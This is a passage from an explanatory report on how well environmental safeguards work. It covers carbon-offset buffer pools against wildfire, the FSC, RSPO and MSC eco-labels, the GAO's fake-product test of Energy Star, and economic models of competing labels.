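By January 2022, projects had contributed 31.0 million credits to the pool, about 19 percent of them to cover wildfire. Six projects had suffered serious fires, and CARB had already cancelled 1.1 million credits from the pool for two of them. For the other four, which burned in 2020 and 2021, the researchers used maps of tree deaths, or data from similar fires, to estimate a loss of 4.6 to 5.7 million credits. Altogether, in less than ten years, fires had used up an estimated 95 to 114 percent of the credits meant to cover a hundred years of fire.

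The researchers assumed that no new projects would join. CARB emphasises that new projects keep adding credits, and that its forests are spread over 29 states, so one bad fire season shouldn't hit them all. But new forests can burn too, so they add liabilities to the pool as well as credits. In *CARB forest offset crediting is conservative* (2022), which reported on a CARB workshop, the Climate Trust, a non-profit that finances carbon projects, said that projects were probably contributing too much to the pool for wildfire. That is hard to reconcile with the Trust's own earlier estimate that fires at three projects had destroyed 6.8 million tonnes, more than Badgley's team had estimated for the same fires.

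Later figures from CARB support the 2022 study. Badgley reported in *California's shrinking buffer pool* (2024) that the pool shrank by more than 3.4 million credits in the last quarter of 2023 and by another 0.97 million in the following quarter. Together with the 1.1 million credits that CARB had cancelled earlier, the total is about 5.5 million, close to the 2022 study's lower estimate. Fires burned a record number of the program's forests in 2024, according to Badgley's *Increasingly active wildfire seasons threaten the sustainability of forest-backed carbon offset programs* (2024).

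The pool still has credits, and CARB has so far been able to cover the losses it has verified, but most of the hundred years the pool must cover are still to come. Owners also may not be doing much to reduce the risk of fire. Herbert and colleagues (2022) found that the amount of fuel available to fires in the program's California forests had, on average, not decreased between 2016 and 2020.

Adverse selection can also weaken the pool. Tanoak helped some owners earn surplus credits, but it is also the tree most vulnerable to sudden oak death, a disease spreading through California and Oregon. Twenty projects had nearly 14.2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide stored in tanoak, according to the 2022 study. If the disease killed half the tanoak in only the cooler forests, the loss would use up 82 percent of the credits set aside for all diseases and insects. If it killed 80 percent of the tanoak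 in all 20 projects, the loss would equal 159 percent of those credits. These scenarios are not forecasts, but a flat rate of 3 percent takes no account of how much tanoak the program has attracted.

The pool also could not make up for over-crediting. It held 24.6 million credits in October 2020, fewer than the estimated surplus of 30.0 million. Some of the pool's credits are presumably surplus too, because projects fill it with a share of their own credits.

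### The fire at Rimba Raya

Fires in Indonesia are now testing Verra's buffer pool. Rimba Raya, the fifth largest offset project in the world, covers 47,237 hectares of forest on carbon-rich peat in southern Borneo. Its developers set it up in 2011 to keep out palm oil plantations, and it has since generated more than 33.6 million credits. Fires entered the project in mid-August 2026, during a very strong El Niño, a climate pattern that brings drought to the region. Badgley used NASA satellite data to show that they had burned more than a quarter of the project by late November, in *Rimba Raya, the fifth largest offset project in the world, has burned* (CarbonPlan, November 30, 2026).

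The new fires burned a quarter of the forest but, by a rough estimate, destroyed less than 2 percent of the credits. When a small part of the project burned in 2010 and 2011, its developers reported a loss of 47.1 credits per hectare. At that rate, the new fires have destroyed about 556,000 credits. Most of the credits are for emissions that plantations would have caused, including from the peat, and a fire may release only part of that carbon. If the drought let these fires burn deeper into the peat than the earlier ones did, the loss could be much larger.

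Verra would normally cover the loss from the 3.8 million credits that Rimba Raya has contributed to the pool, nearly seven times as many as it should need. However, Verra has put all 3.8 million on hold, so it can't currently use them to cover a fire. Badgley doesn't know why, but suspects the hold is connected to the project's legal problems. *The Rimba Raya REDD project has been severely burned in Indonesia's wildfire catastrophe* (Lang, 2026) reports that the Indonesian government revoked the project's licence in 2024, and that Volkswagen bought 9 million of the project's credits in 2023.

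Verra could release the credits, or cancel some that other projects have contributed. The whole pool held 72 million credits in 2025, enough to cover a loss of this size, but the second option would use other projects' credits to cover the fire while Rimba Raya's own contribution went unused. Verra has rarely had to draw on the pool in public, and Badgley says it is unclear which credits it will use this time.

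## Labels for timber, palm oil and fish

Labels for timber, palm oil and fish mostly certify that a producer follows certain practices. Such a label can be accurate without changing anything, because the producer may have already followed those practices before certification.

### How the three labels work

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO) and the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) run the best-known eco-labels for timber, palm oil and fish.

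| | FSC | RSPO | MSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | 1993 | 2004 | 1997 |
| Founders | Conservation groups | The conservation group WWF, Unilever and others in the palm oil trade | WWF and Unilever |
| Who picks and pays the certifier | The forest owner or company | The grower | The fishery |
| Label body's main income | Fees from certificate holders | Members' dues and fees on certified oil | Logo fees and grants |

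Conservation groups set up FSC after governments at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio failed to agree on a convention against tropical deforestation. The FSC standard has ten principles and dozens of more detailed criteria (Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter, 2015, *Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?*). They cover obeying the law, workers' and Indigenous people's rights, planning, monitoring and the protection of especially valuable forest. Certificates last five years, with an inspection every year. Manufacturers and traders who handle certified wood need a different certificate, which covers the supply chain rather than forest management.

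The main study of the RSPO label covers its mid-2010s standard, which did not ban all deforestation. Growers could not clear primary forest or land with a high conservation value for new plantings after November 2005. They also had to leave strips of vegetation along rivers, avoid using fire and get the consent of local communities. But they could still clear forest that loggers had damaged, and plant up to 100 hectares on peat.

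MSC has certifiers score a fishery out of 100 on each of 28 indicators, grouped under three principles: a healthy fish stock, a low impact on the rest of the ecosystem, and effective management. Under the rules MSC describes, a fishery fails if any score is below 60 or if its average under any principle is below 80. For each score between 60 and 80, the certifier sets a condition, meaning an improvement the fishery must make within five years. A fishery that scored 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 under one principle would therefore pass that principle, with two conditions.

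The label bodies earn more when companies sell more certified goods, although they don't receive the certifiers' fees. MSC charges companies for using its logo, based on the volume of seafood. *A review of formal objections to Marine Stewardship Council fisheries certifications* (Christian, Ainley and colleagues, 2013) reports that these fees grew from 7 percent of MSC's budget in 2006 to 49.4 percent, or US$10.2 million, in 2011. *Seafood Stewardship in Crisis* (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2010) called for MSC to change its process to avoid a possible financial incentive to certify large fisheries.

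### What FSC certification changes in a forest

Owners who already manage their forests well have little to change, so they are the most likely to apply for a label. Simply comparing certified forests with uncertified ones therefore gives the label credit for practices the owners already followed. Economists call this problem self-selection. It was especially likely in Mexico, where early promoters of FSC concentrated on forests that already had good managers.

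Blackman and colleagues tried to remove this bias from their study of 64 certified Mexican forests. They estimated how likely each forest in their data was to seek certification, given its size, its distance from a city and other features. They then matched each certified forest with the four uncertified ones in the same region whose likelihood was closest. Finally, they used satellite data from 2001 to 2012 to compare how much of each forest people cleared in years with and without a certificate. Comparing a forest with itself removes the effect of anything about it that stays the same, such as an unusually careful community.

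The study found no detectable effect of certification on deforestation. It estimated slightly more clearing under certification, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The result was the same in the north and the south of the country, and in forests where loggers take only selected trees. The journal version, *Does eco-certification stem tropical deforestation?* (2018), reached the same conclusion.

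Certification may still have had an effect. The matched forests lost only about 0.11 percent of their area a year, or 21 hectares for a certified forest of average size, so there was little deforestation to prevent. By a rough calculation from the published margins of error, certification could have reduced clearing by about a quarter without the researchers detecting it. Some certificates also covered only part of a forest, but the researchers had to measure all of it. Satellite data on cleared land can't show whether loggers built fewer roads or treated their workers better.

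Auditors' reports list what a forest owner must correct to get or keep a certificate, so they give some idea of what certification demands in practice. In an earlier study, Blackman and other researchers reviewed more than 1,000 such demands made of 35 Mexican forests and found that most concerned minor procedures. But in 2005, Newsom and Hewitt examined 129 randomly chosen forests in 21 countries and found that most demands required real changes on the ground. Certification may therefore have demanded unusually little in Mexico, although an auditor's demand doesn't show how much the forest benefited.

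Blackman and colleagues found only six earlier studies that tried to allow for self-selection. In Peru and Cameroon, researchers saw no reduction in deforestation. In Sweden, certified owners broke the rules on valuable forest areas as often as uncertified owners did. The effects in the Brazilian Amazon were minor. In Honduras, certified loggers used gentler methods, but fewer trees grew back.

The most favourable of the six came from Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo. In *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia*, Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak (2015) matched villages in certified logging concessions with similar villages in ordinary ones. They estimated that FSC had reduced deforestation by 5 percentage points between 2000 and 2008. Air pollution was 31 percent less common, and respiratory infections were 32 percent less common. But certification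 increased the area of gaps inside the forest by an average of 4 square kilometres.

Only four concessions in Kalimantan had certificates, and most had received them in about 2006, which left two years to see an effect. The air pollution data came from village surveys, which recorded only whether a village reported any pollution. Certification may plausibly have benefited forests in a place where people were clearing them fast, but four companies are too few to show how others would respond to it.

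The best recent evidence for FSC comes from a study of mammals. *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC* (Zwerts, Sterck and colleagues, 2024) compares seven certified concessions in Gabon and the Republic of Congo with seven nearby ones that had no FSC certificate. The researchers set up automatic cameras at 474 places, choosing sites at similar distances from roads, rivers and villages. The cameras took nearly 1.3 million photos, and mammals appeared 1.5 times as often in the certified concessions.

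The difference was greatest for the large animals that hunters prefer.

| Mammals | Encounters in FSC concessions, compared with non-FSC |
|---|---|
| Over 100 kg | 2.7 times |
| 30–100 kg | 2.5 times |
| 10–30 kg | 3.5 times |
| Under 10 kg | No difference |

Logging roads let hunters into remote forest. FSC-certified companies close old roads, forbid workers to transport wild meat, supply them with other meat and pay for patrols. Zwerts and colleagues also found fewer signs of hunting in the certified concessions, which supports this explanation. If the certified land were simply better habitat, small mammals should probably have been more common there too.

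However, the researchers had no photos from before certification, so the study is weaker than the Mexican one at ruling out self-selection. Companies that already controlled hunting may have been more likely to apply. One certified company also refused to let the researchers in. Forest elephants, which appeared 2.5 times as often in certified concessions, range across several concessions and avoid places where people hunt them. Some may have moved in from nearby concessions, which would raise the number in certified forest without adding elephants to the region.

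### Certified companies accused of harm

Even where certification helps on average, auditors can miss serious abuses. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) argued this in *Deforestation Inc.* (2023), a nine-month investigation by reporters from 28 countries. It reported that environmental groups, local communities and government agencies had accused more than 340 certified companies of environmental crimes or other wrongdoing since 1998. The accusations included logging in Indigenous forests and protected reserves, using false permits and importing illegal timber. ICIJ identified 48 auditing firms that had approved companies accused in this way.

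The journalists collected inspection records, court filings, import data, auditors' reports, sanctions and certificates. They reviewed nearly 2,000 cases involving 410 companies in at least 50 countries, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN). They then checked which companies had held certificates.

The figure of 340 is a count of accusations, so it can't show how often certification fails. The journalists started with companies that someone had accused, and they had no comparable count of certified companies with clean records. An allegation by a campaign group is also weaker evidence than a court judgment. The list includes furniture makers and timber traders as well as companies that manage forests, and it isn't limited to FSC certificates.

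The same investigation found that about 50 of the companies held a certificate when authorities fined them. Buyers therefore can't take a certificate as proof of a clean record. This doesn't prove that the auditors were careless, since a company may break the law in one forest and hold a certificate for another.

### Palm oil plantations with little forest left

Self-selection had a much larger effect on the palm oil label. In *Effect of oil palm sustainability certification on deforestation and fire in Indonesia*, Carlson, Heilmayr and colleagues (2017) mapped 2,331 plantations, of which 163 had RSPO certification or had begun the process. They matched certified plantations with similar uncertified ones that had been losing forest at about the same rate up to 2008, then used satellite data to compare what happened to the remaining forest.

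Certified plantations lost 6.6 percent of their remaining forest a year. Without certification, they would have lost an estimated 9.8 percent, so the label reduced deforestation by a third. The reduction was 40 percent in Kalimantan, but the researchers detected none in Sumatra. They also detected no effect on the clearing of peat forest and found no good evidence that certification reduced fires.

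The result also depends on what counts as forest. Carlson and colleagues counted only land with more than 90 percent tree cover, to exclude old farmland and forest that was growing back. When they lowered the threshold to 60 or 30 percent, the effect was no longer significant. One would expect this pattern if growers followed RSPO's rules, which protected primary forest but allowed growers to clear much of the rest.

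The one-third reduction applied to very little forest. By 2015, certified plantations held 330 square kilometres of forest, less than 1 percent of the 38,286 left in all Indonesian oil palm plantations. The researchers estimated that certification had saved about 21 square kilometres in total, while plantations in Kalimantan and Sumatra had lost nearly 24,000 square kilometres of forest over 15 years.

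Certified plantations had so little forest because growers had cleared it long before. Growers had started 91 percent of the certified plantations before RSPO existed. In 2000, forest covered 12 percent of the land in certified plantations, compared with 36 percent in uncertified ones. Companies with several plantations usually certified the oldest first. They had practical reasons, since RSPO requires a working mill, and a company has to plant a lot of land before a mill is worth running. But those were also the plantations where a limit on clearing forest restricted growers least.

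A label can fail the additionality test just as a carbon credit can. Suppose a country has 100 plantations that produce equal amounts of oil. Twenty have no forest left, and each of the other 80 clears 100 hectares a year. A new label forbids clearing, and the 20 join because it costs them almost nothing. Certified growers now produce a fifth of the country's oil, all of it from land where nobody is clearing forest. But the country still loses 8,000 hectares a year, because the other 80 sell to buyers who don't ask for a label. The 20 members save no forest by joining, while any one of the other 80 would save 100 hectares a year if it joined and stopped clearing.

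This fault is less serious than over-crediting in one respect, because a shopper who buys certified oil from an old plantation isn't using it to offset emissions. The label is misleading only if buyers think their purchase saved a forest. It also helps companies avoid buying from growers who are clearing land now, since recent deforestation was lower on certified plantations.

Some companies may have cleared more forest to finish before the rules applied. When Carlson and colleagues matched plantations on their history only up to 2003, the year before RSPO began, they found 36 percent more deforestation in the certified group four to eight years before certification. Deforestation was 20 percent lower after certification, but that difference could be due to chance. The earlier clearing may instead mean that these plantations were at a busier stage of development. But if companies did hurry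 to clear land, comparing plantations only after certification makes the label look more effective than it was.

The selection problem could shrink over time. RSPO expects members to certify all their plantations eventually, and companies with some left to certify were each adding an average of 0.87 plantations a year. But Indonesian law required companies to plant all the usable land they leased, including forest. A company that wanted RSPO's approval could avoid the conflict between this law and RSPO's standard by not leasing forested land, but that left the forest to companies with no interest in the label.

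Kimberly Carlson told Mongabay (2017) that the RSPO standard as then written was not enough for companies that had promised to buy only deforestation-free oil, though she did not think her findings meant that "everybody should drop the RSPO and run to something else". RSPO already offered a stricter optional standard for such buyers. In November 2018 its members tightened the main one too, banning new planting on peat and the clearing of forests that store a lot of carbon. The study's data end in 2015, so they can't show how well the stricter rules work. Carlson and colleagues had also pointed out that a higher standard gives growers with the most forest to protect more reason to stay out, and that small growers may not be able to afford it.

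### Objections to certified fisheries

MSC lets outsiders challenge a certifier's decision before a fishery receives its certificate. Anyone who took part in the assessment has 15 working days to object after the certifier publishes its final draft report. An independent adjudicator, usually a lawyer, then tries to settle the dispute and holds a hearing if the two sides can't agree.

Christian and colleagues reviewed all 19 objections filed up to the end of 2012. Only one stopped a certification. Marine Scotland, a government body, filed it over mackerel fishing by the Faroe Islands, which had left international talks and set their own catch limit. The other objections concerned 17 fisheries, all of which were certified. These made up 12 percent of the 141 certified fisheries with available data, but 35 percent of the certified catch. The Bering Sea pollock fishery accounted for more than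 half of the 17 fisheries' catch.

Some of the 18 unsuccessful objections ended without a ruling on their merits. A Danish conservation group withdrew because of the cost, a Mexican group reached an agreement with the fishery, and a Danish citizen never paid the fee. Objecting cost US$15,000 for many years and about US$8,000 by 2013, although MSC disputed Christian and colleagues' account of its fees.

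An objector also had to do more than show that a score was too high. Under the rules in force at the time, the adjudicator could send a score back if the certifier had got an important fact wrong, ignored important evidence or reached a decision that "no reasonable certification body" could have reached. Courts often review official decisions in a similar way, and this approach means that a lawyer does not have to assess fish stocks. But if the standard is vague, many different scores are reasonable, and objections to generous ones will usually fail.

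Managers of the Pacific hake fishery in the United States and Canada were supposed to reduce catches once the stock fell below 40 percent of its unfished size, and stop fishing at 10 percent. The stock was below 40 percent when the certification assessment began in 2007, yet the 2008 catch limits were the highest ever. Canadian scientists took the unusual step of writing a minority report against them. A new stock assessment in 2009 supported the Canadians, but the certifier did not consider it because it came out during the certification process. The adjudicator accepted this and added that the fishery could have passed even with the new figures. By 2012 the stock had not collapsed, but it was still below the 40 percent target.

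Objectors to certifying the Gulf of Alaska pollock fishery pointed to court rulings that the fishery had not complied with national law. MSC's standard requires respect for laws, but MSC later explained that "Respect for laws is different to compliance with laws." A certifier can therefore follow the standard correctly and approve a fishery that many shoppers would expect to fail.

MSC's label is pass-or-fail, so it can also hide large differences between the fisheries that pass. Canadian boats catch swordfish with harpoons or longlines, which are fishing lines with many hooks. The longline boats caught about 20,000 swordfish a year, along with roughly 100,000 sharks, 1,200 loggerhead turtles and 170 leatherback turtles. They barely passed on ecosystem impact, with six conditions. The harpoon boats caught only swordfish and got a perfect score. They had sought certification partly to show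 customers that their fishing was better, but swordfish caught by either method carries the same label.

Claire Christian's co-authors included staff of Greenpeace, Oceana and other groups that had filed some of the objections. Objections are also a poor measure of how many certified fisheries are harmful. Groups can afford to challenge only a few, and some objectors had commercial interests, such as a Spanish association of tuna producers that challenged a Pacific tuna fishery. The review's examples of what the rules allowed are stronger evidence than its count of 19 objections.

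### How many certified stocks were overfished

Froese and Proelss estimated in 2012 that 31 percent of certified stocks were overfished, meaning smaller than the size that gives the largest catch year after year. In *Rebuttal to Froese and Proelss "Evaluation and legal assessment of certified seafood"* (2013), Agnew, Gutiérrez and colleagues objected that this was not the internationally accepted definition and that the estimates of stock size were unrealistic. Agnew's group put the limit for overfishing at about half that size. If a stock that would give the largest catch at 100,000 tonnes had shrunk to 70,000, Froese and Proelss would call it overfished, while MSC would call it depleted and in need of rebuilding.

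The choice of definition doesn't settle whether these stocks deserved a label. By MSC's count at the time, 27 percent of 45 certified stocks were depleted and 16 percent were subject to overfishing, meaning boats were taking fish too fast. MSC's rules allow a depleted stock to pass if it is recovering, so the overfishing figure is more worrying. These figures are more than a decade old and are weak evidence about today's certified stocks.

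MSC argues that certification pushes fisheries to improve. In 2011 it commissioned a study from MRAG, one of its certifiers. On the stock health indicator, 9 percent of fisheries rose from below 80 to 80 or more after certification, but another 9 percent fell below 80. MRAG blamed the declines on changes in how certifiers scored fisheries. The study suggested that most improvement came while fisheries were preparing to apply. If so, comparing fisheries before and after certification would miss much of the benefit. For palm oil, the same comparison may instead miss some of the harm, because it may have come before certification.

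### MSC's reply and its next standard

In June 2013, WholeFoods Magazine reported that MSC had called that year's review incorrect, misleading and poorly referenced. MSC mainly argued that neither side simply wins or loses an objection, because most of the fisheries had made changes as a result of the objection process or after certification.

MSC has since published figures to support this. Objectors have challenged 46 completed assessments since 2001, and by MSC's own analysis four out of five of these objections led to a change in the assessment. For example, objectors feared that a Chilean hake fishery's gear would trap albatrosses, and the fishery agreed to use devices that keep cables underwater, away from the birds. The adjudicator dismissed just over 10 percent of the objections without any change.

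Both sides' figures can be right. Two of the 46 challenges, about 4 percent, kept a fishery from being certified, close to the one in 19 that Christian and colleagues counted. The procedure seems to be fairly good at improving assessments but very unlikely to stop a certification. The four out of five challenges that led to changes vary in importance, since those changes range from a revised score to a new plan for protecting seabirds.

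The program has meanwhile grown to 600 certified fisheries, which catch more than 70 percent of the world's whitefish and over half of its tuna, according to *Record Number of Fisheries Engaged in MSC Global Program* (Ohlemeier, 2026). The same article puts annual sales of labelled seafood at 1.5 million tonnes and US$1.6 billion, or only about US$1 a kilogram. MSC's *A Decade of Change* (2026) gives a much more plausible figure of more than US$16 billion.

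MSC is revising its standard, and a public consultation runs until December 8, 2026. Strong (2026) reports in *MSC seeks feedback on fisheries standards* that the proposals include stricter assessment of harm to endangered species and new requirements for observers and cameras on boats. Both relate to the complaints about Canadian swordfish, where observers had covered only 5 percent of the fishing. Other proposals concern stocks that several countries share, as in the Faroese mackerel dispute, and the tracing of fish from boat to shop. In 2011, DNA tests found that three of 36 fish sold as certified Patagonian toothfish were another species.

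MSC also wants to remove unnecessary complexity and make certifiers' decisions more consistent. Clearer rules would give certifiers less discretion to be lenient, as long as MSC doesn't simplify the rules by weakening the requirements. MSC plans to publish the new standard in September 2027 and start using it six months later. None of the main proposals would change who chooses and pays the certifier.

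## Hundreds of competing labels and what they are worth

The labels for timber, palm oil and fish are among the best known of several hundred eco-labels. Producers can often choose among competing labels, and some choose one whose claims nobody checks.

### Counting the labels

Marrucci (2021) reported that the Ecolabel Index, the largest global directory, was tracking 457 eco-labels in 199 countries. The true number is probably higher, because a directory can easily miss a logo that a company designed for its own packaging. Marrucci complains of a "horde" of private and self-declared labels, almost always released without an outside assessment.

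The European Commission published several findings with its *Green Claims Directive* (2023), a proposed law on environmental claims. The findings come from three exercises that people often confuse with one another.

| Exercise | What it covered | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Study of labels, published in October 2021 | 232 active eco-labels in the EU | Almost half had weak verification or none |
| Inventory of claims, 2020 | 150 environmental claims on many kinds of product | 53.3% were vague, misleading or unfounded, and 40% were unsubstantiated |
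| Check by consumer authorities, November 2020 | 344 sustainability claims | In 57.5% of cases, the company gave too little information to judge accuracy |

The Commission and campaigners often quote a figure of 230 labels, which comes from the only one of these studies that deals specifically with labels. On its *Green claims* page, the Commission also counts 100 labels for green energy.

The study counted labels, not the products that carry them, so it doesn't show that half of all labelled products are unchecked. A logo on one brand of soap counts as much as the official EU Ecolabel, which covered 116,692 products in March 2026, according to the European Commission's *EU Ecolabel surges ahead* (2026). The 344 claims are also a poor guide to claims in general, because the authorities chose ones that already looked dubious.

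### A gas-powered alarm clock

Energy Star is a US government label for products that use less energy than ordinary models, a claim that should be easy to check. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started it in 1992 and later shared the work with the Department of Energy. By 2009, the label covered more than 40,000 models from over 2,400 manufacturers.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, tested the Energy Star program by setting up four fake manufacturers with websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones (*Energy Star Program*, 2010). All four became Energy Star partners within two weeks. Nobody from the program phoned them or visited their addresses, and they could download the label before any of their products had been approved.

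The investigators then submitted 20 invented products. Energy Star approved 15, rejected two and had not ruled on the other three when the investigation ended. Jonathan Meyer, one of the investigators, said in Graham's *Energy Star Approval Gets Tougher* that they began with fairly common products and moved on to odder ones when the common ones passed without real scrutiny.

| Invented product | Energy Star's response |
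|---|---|
| Computer monitor | Approved within 30 minutes |
| Refrigerator | Approved and listed online within 24 hours |
| Dehumidifier 20% more efficient than any on the list | Approved after the fake company confirmed the figure by email |
| Alarm clock powered by petrol, the size of a small generator | Approved without questions |
| Air cleaner, pictured as a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached | Approved in 11 days |
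| Ventilating fan | Rejected because a trade association had no record of testing it |
| Compact fluorescent bulb | Rejected because no designated laboratory had certified it |

Manufacturers reported their own energy figures, and for most products nobody verified them. An automated system processed the alarm clock's application and would have alerted staff only if the figures had looked unusual. EPA officials told GAO that probably nobody had read the product description, which said the clock was "easy on your electric bill, and surprisingly quiet".

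Only four of the 20 products needed any outside verification, and that requirement worked only when someone checked with the tester. Energy Star staff contacted the outside body about the fan, found that it had never tested the product, and rejected it. The bulb failed in a similar way. For the air cleaner, the investigators left out the file number of a required safety test, then said by email that the product met the standard, and Energy Star took their word for it. Energy Star never responded about the fourth product, a string of decorative lights with results from an invented laboratory.

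An EPA official said the certifications did consumers no harm because the products didn't exist, according to Green Building Advisor's *The Energy Star Audit Wobble*. But real companies had tried to order from two of the fake firms after finding them on the Energy Star website. Federal agencies also had to buy certified products in many categories, and about US$300 million of public money was funding rebates for efficient appliances.

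The agencies' better argument was that products were also checked after they went on sale. The agencies tested some popular models, and manufacturers tested their competitors' products and reported violations. This sometimes worked. After competitors complained about LG's refrigerators, the Department of Energy ordered the company to remove the label from some of them by January 2010. GAO did not examine these checks, and it invented figures for its products that all met the program's criteria. Its test therefore shows that a dishonest manufacturer could easily get the label, but not how many real products fell short.

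### Energy Star after the test

The agencies were already planning to require independent testing, and the scandal sped this up. Since 2011, an EPA-recognised laboratory has had to test each product, and a separate certification body has had to review the results, before the manufacturer can use the label. Certification bodies also retest a sample of models every year. The manufacturer still pays for the work, but a rival or the government can repeat the laboratory's measurements.

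Independent testing stops a company from inventing its figures, but the company can still design a product around the test. In 2016 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental group, found that some televisions switched off their energy-saving features when the owner changed the picture settings. A laboratory that used the factory settings would correctly measure the lower energy use, while many households would use more electricity and pay for it.

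*Bunching with the Stars* (2022), a study of the US refrigerator market by the economist Sébastien Houde, found that manufacturers offered many models that only just met the Energy Star requirement and charged more for certified ones. The label seems to have changed what companies built, but it gave them little reason to exceed the requirement. Researchers have not been able to show a comparable effect on companies for some forest certificates.

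In 2025 the Trump administration planned to close the program, but Congress kept funding for it in the 2026 budget.

### What economists expect from competing labels

In some markets, producers pick the easiest label, and competition drives standards down until a label means nothing. Three economic models explain why this happens in those markets and not in others. The models differ in their details, but one invented example can illustrate all three.

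Suppose an expert could score every forest from 0 to 100 on how well its owner manages it, and the scores were spread evenly. A lenient label accepts any forest that scores at least 20, and a strict one requires at least 60. Forests that would qualify for the lenient label average 60, and those that would qualify for the strict one average 80. Buyers pay extra for wood if they expect the forest it came from to score at least 55.

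In Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole's model of how sellers choose a certifier (*A Model of Forum Shopping*, 2006), buyers know how strict each certifier is, so a seller picks the most lenient one whose approval will still persuade them. If forests that pass the lenient test average 60, and buyers require an average of 55 to pay the higher price, the lenient label is enough. But in a hypothetical region with a history of illegal logging, where scores run only from 0 to 80, forests that pass the lenient test average 50, which is too low, while those that pass the strict test average 70. Owners there need the strict label to get the higher price.

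Sellers with a weak reputation therefore need a tougher certifier, or must offer buyers something else, such as a lower price. Sellers shop for leniency in this model, but a certifier that is too lenient gets no business because its approval is worthless to them. That limit on leniency disappears if buyers can't tell a lenient certifier from a strict one.

*Competing Environmental Labels* (Carolyn Fischer and Thomas Lyon, 2014) models two labels, one set by campaigners to help the environment and one set by an industry association to raise its members' profits. Even when both labels are accurate and buyers understand what each one means, adding the industry label can leave the environment worse off than the campaigners' label alone.

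To see why, suppose owners now start at zero and improve only as far as their label requires. With the strict label alone, 30 owners join and each improves by 60 points, for a total of 1,800 points. The industry then introduces the lenient label. Ten of the 30 switch to it and let their forests decline by 40 points each, a loss of 400. If 15 owners who had no label join the lenient one, they add 20 points each, or 300, and the total falls to 1,700. If 25 join, they add 500 and the total rises to 1,900. In this example, the lenient label does more good than harm only if it attracts more than two newcomers for each owner who leaves the strict one.

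In *Label Confusion: The Groucho Effect of Uncertain Standards* (2011), Rick Harbaugh, John Maxwell and Béatrice Roussillon dropped the assumption that buyers know the standard behind a label. The title refers to Groucho Marx's joke that he wouldn't join any club that would have him as a member. Similarly, a buyer who sees a label on a product with a bad reputation suspects that the label is easy to get.

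Suppose a buyer sees an unfamiliar logo and thinks it equally likely to be the strict label or the lenient one. A well-regarded company would have a 60 percent chance of passing the strict test and a 90 percent chance of passing the lenient one. If that company has the logo, the probability that the logo is the strict label is

0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.9) = 40 percent

A company with a bad reputation might have a 10 percent chance of passing the strict test and a 50 percent chance of passing the lenient one. If it has the same logo, the probability is

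0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5) = 17 percent

Buyers trust an eco-label least on the products that most need it. When a disreputable company displays a label, it can also make buyers trust that label less on other products, which harms the companies that earned it honestly. Harbaugh and his co-authors found that having more labels makes the problem worse, because a company with something to hide has more chances to find one that is easy to get.

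Competition among labels is most likely to lower standards when buyers can't compare them and when the producers who join a new label would otherwise have joined a stricter one. It does less damage, and may help, when large buyers understand how the labels differ and the new label mainly attracts producers who had no label before.

### The Forest Stewardship Council and its rivals

The rivalry between timber labels resembles the one Fischer and Lyon describe. The American Forest & Paper Association, a trade body, launched the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) in 1994, a year after conservation groups founded FSC. European forest owners set up a third scheme in 1999, now called the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC), which recognises national standards, including SFI's. PEFC covers far more forest than FSC, although many forests have both certificates.

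SFI was a weak check at first because companies reported on themselves. It later added outside audits, a product label and a board independent of the trade association. In *Comparing forest certification schemes* (2010), Christine Overdevest argued that public comparisons with FSC had pushed the industry schemes to raise their standards. Campaigners published lists showing where SFI and PEFC fell short, and the schemes closed some of the gaps.

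Large customers gave those comparisons some influence. Home Depot, the US hardware chain, promised in 1999 to favour certified wood after protests at its stores. For years the US Green Building Council, which runs the LEED label for buildings, gave its credit for certified wood only to FSC products, so architects who wanted the credit had to check which label the timber carried. This fits Lerner and Tirole's model, in which a seller needs a certifier that the buyer will accept. In 2016 the Council began accepting SFI and other schemes under an alternative route, so the backers of an industry label can also win acceptance for it by persuading the organisation that decides which labels count.

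FSC has had to compromise too. It lets manufacturers label products that mix certified and uncertified wood, as long as the uncertified wood doesn't come from the worst sources, such as illegal logging. This made it much easier to supply large factories, but some environmental groups strongly dislike it. Competition may have encouraged the concession, but FSC would have had trouble finding enough certified wood even without a rival.

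The forest labels are therefore good evidence against a simple race to the bottom, but weaker evidence that competition helped forests. Overdevest compared rules and procedures, and stricter rules don't always change what happens in the forests, as the Mexican study of FSC suggests. In Fischer and Lyon's model, whether the rival labels did good or harm depends on how many SFI and PEFC members would have joined FSC if it had been the only label, and nobody knows that number.

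### Whose labels shoppers trust

Shoppers know less about labels than Home Depot does. Nicole Darnall, Hyunjung Ji and Diego Vázquez-Brust surveyed more than 1,200 consumers for *Third-Party Certification, Sponsorship, and Consumers' Ecolabel Use* (2018). People who trusted governments or environmental groups for information were more likely to use those organisations' labels, but they did not distinguish between labels with and without an outside check. People who distrusted business avoided labels from business associations, although an outside auditor could partly offset this.

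These shoppers relied on the sponsor's name instead of verification. That saves time and puts some pressure on industry labels to hire auditors, as SFI did, but it puts much less on a government or a charity. Energy Star had a government's name and very few checks, and GAO's investigators could exploit the trust that came with it. The survey recorded what people said about their shopping, so it may overstate how much attention they actually pay to labels.

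Trust in environmental statements on products is generally low. Respondents to a 2020 public consultation rated theirs at an average of 1.57 out of 4, the European Commission reported. People chose whether to take part, so the sample probably includes many with strong views.

### A label for carbon credits

One remedy for confusion over labels is an organisation that judges them. The Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market (ICVCM) does this for carbon credits. Credits can carry its Core Carbon Principles label if the council has approved both their program and their method. It doesn't inspect individual projects.

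In 2024 it approved all the large programs it had assessed, including Verra, Gold Standard and ACR, so its decisions on methods matter more. In June it approved methods for capturing landfill gas and for destroying gases that damage the ozone layer. In August it rejected eight methods for renewable energy because their tests of additionality were not rigorous enough. Those methods accounted for about 236 million unused credits, nearly a third of the market. In November it approved three methods for avoided deforestation, including VM0048, which replaces the methods behind Verra's disputed forest credits. It approved some newer methods for cookstoves in 2025 and rejected several older ones.

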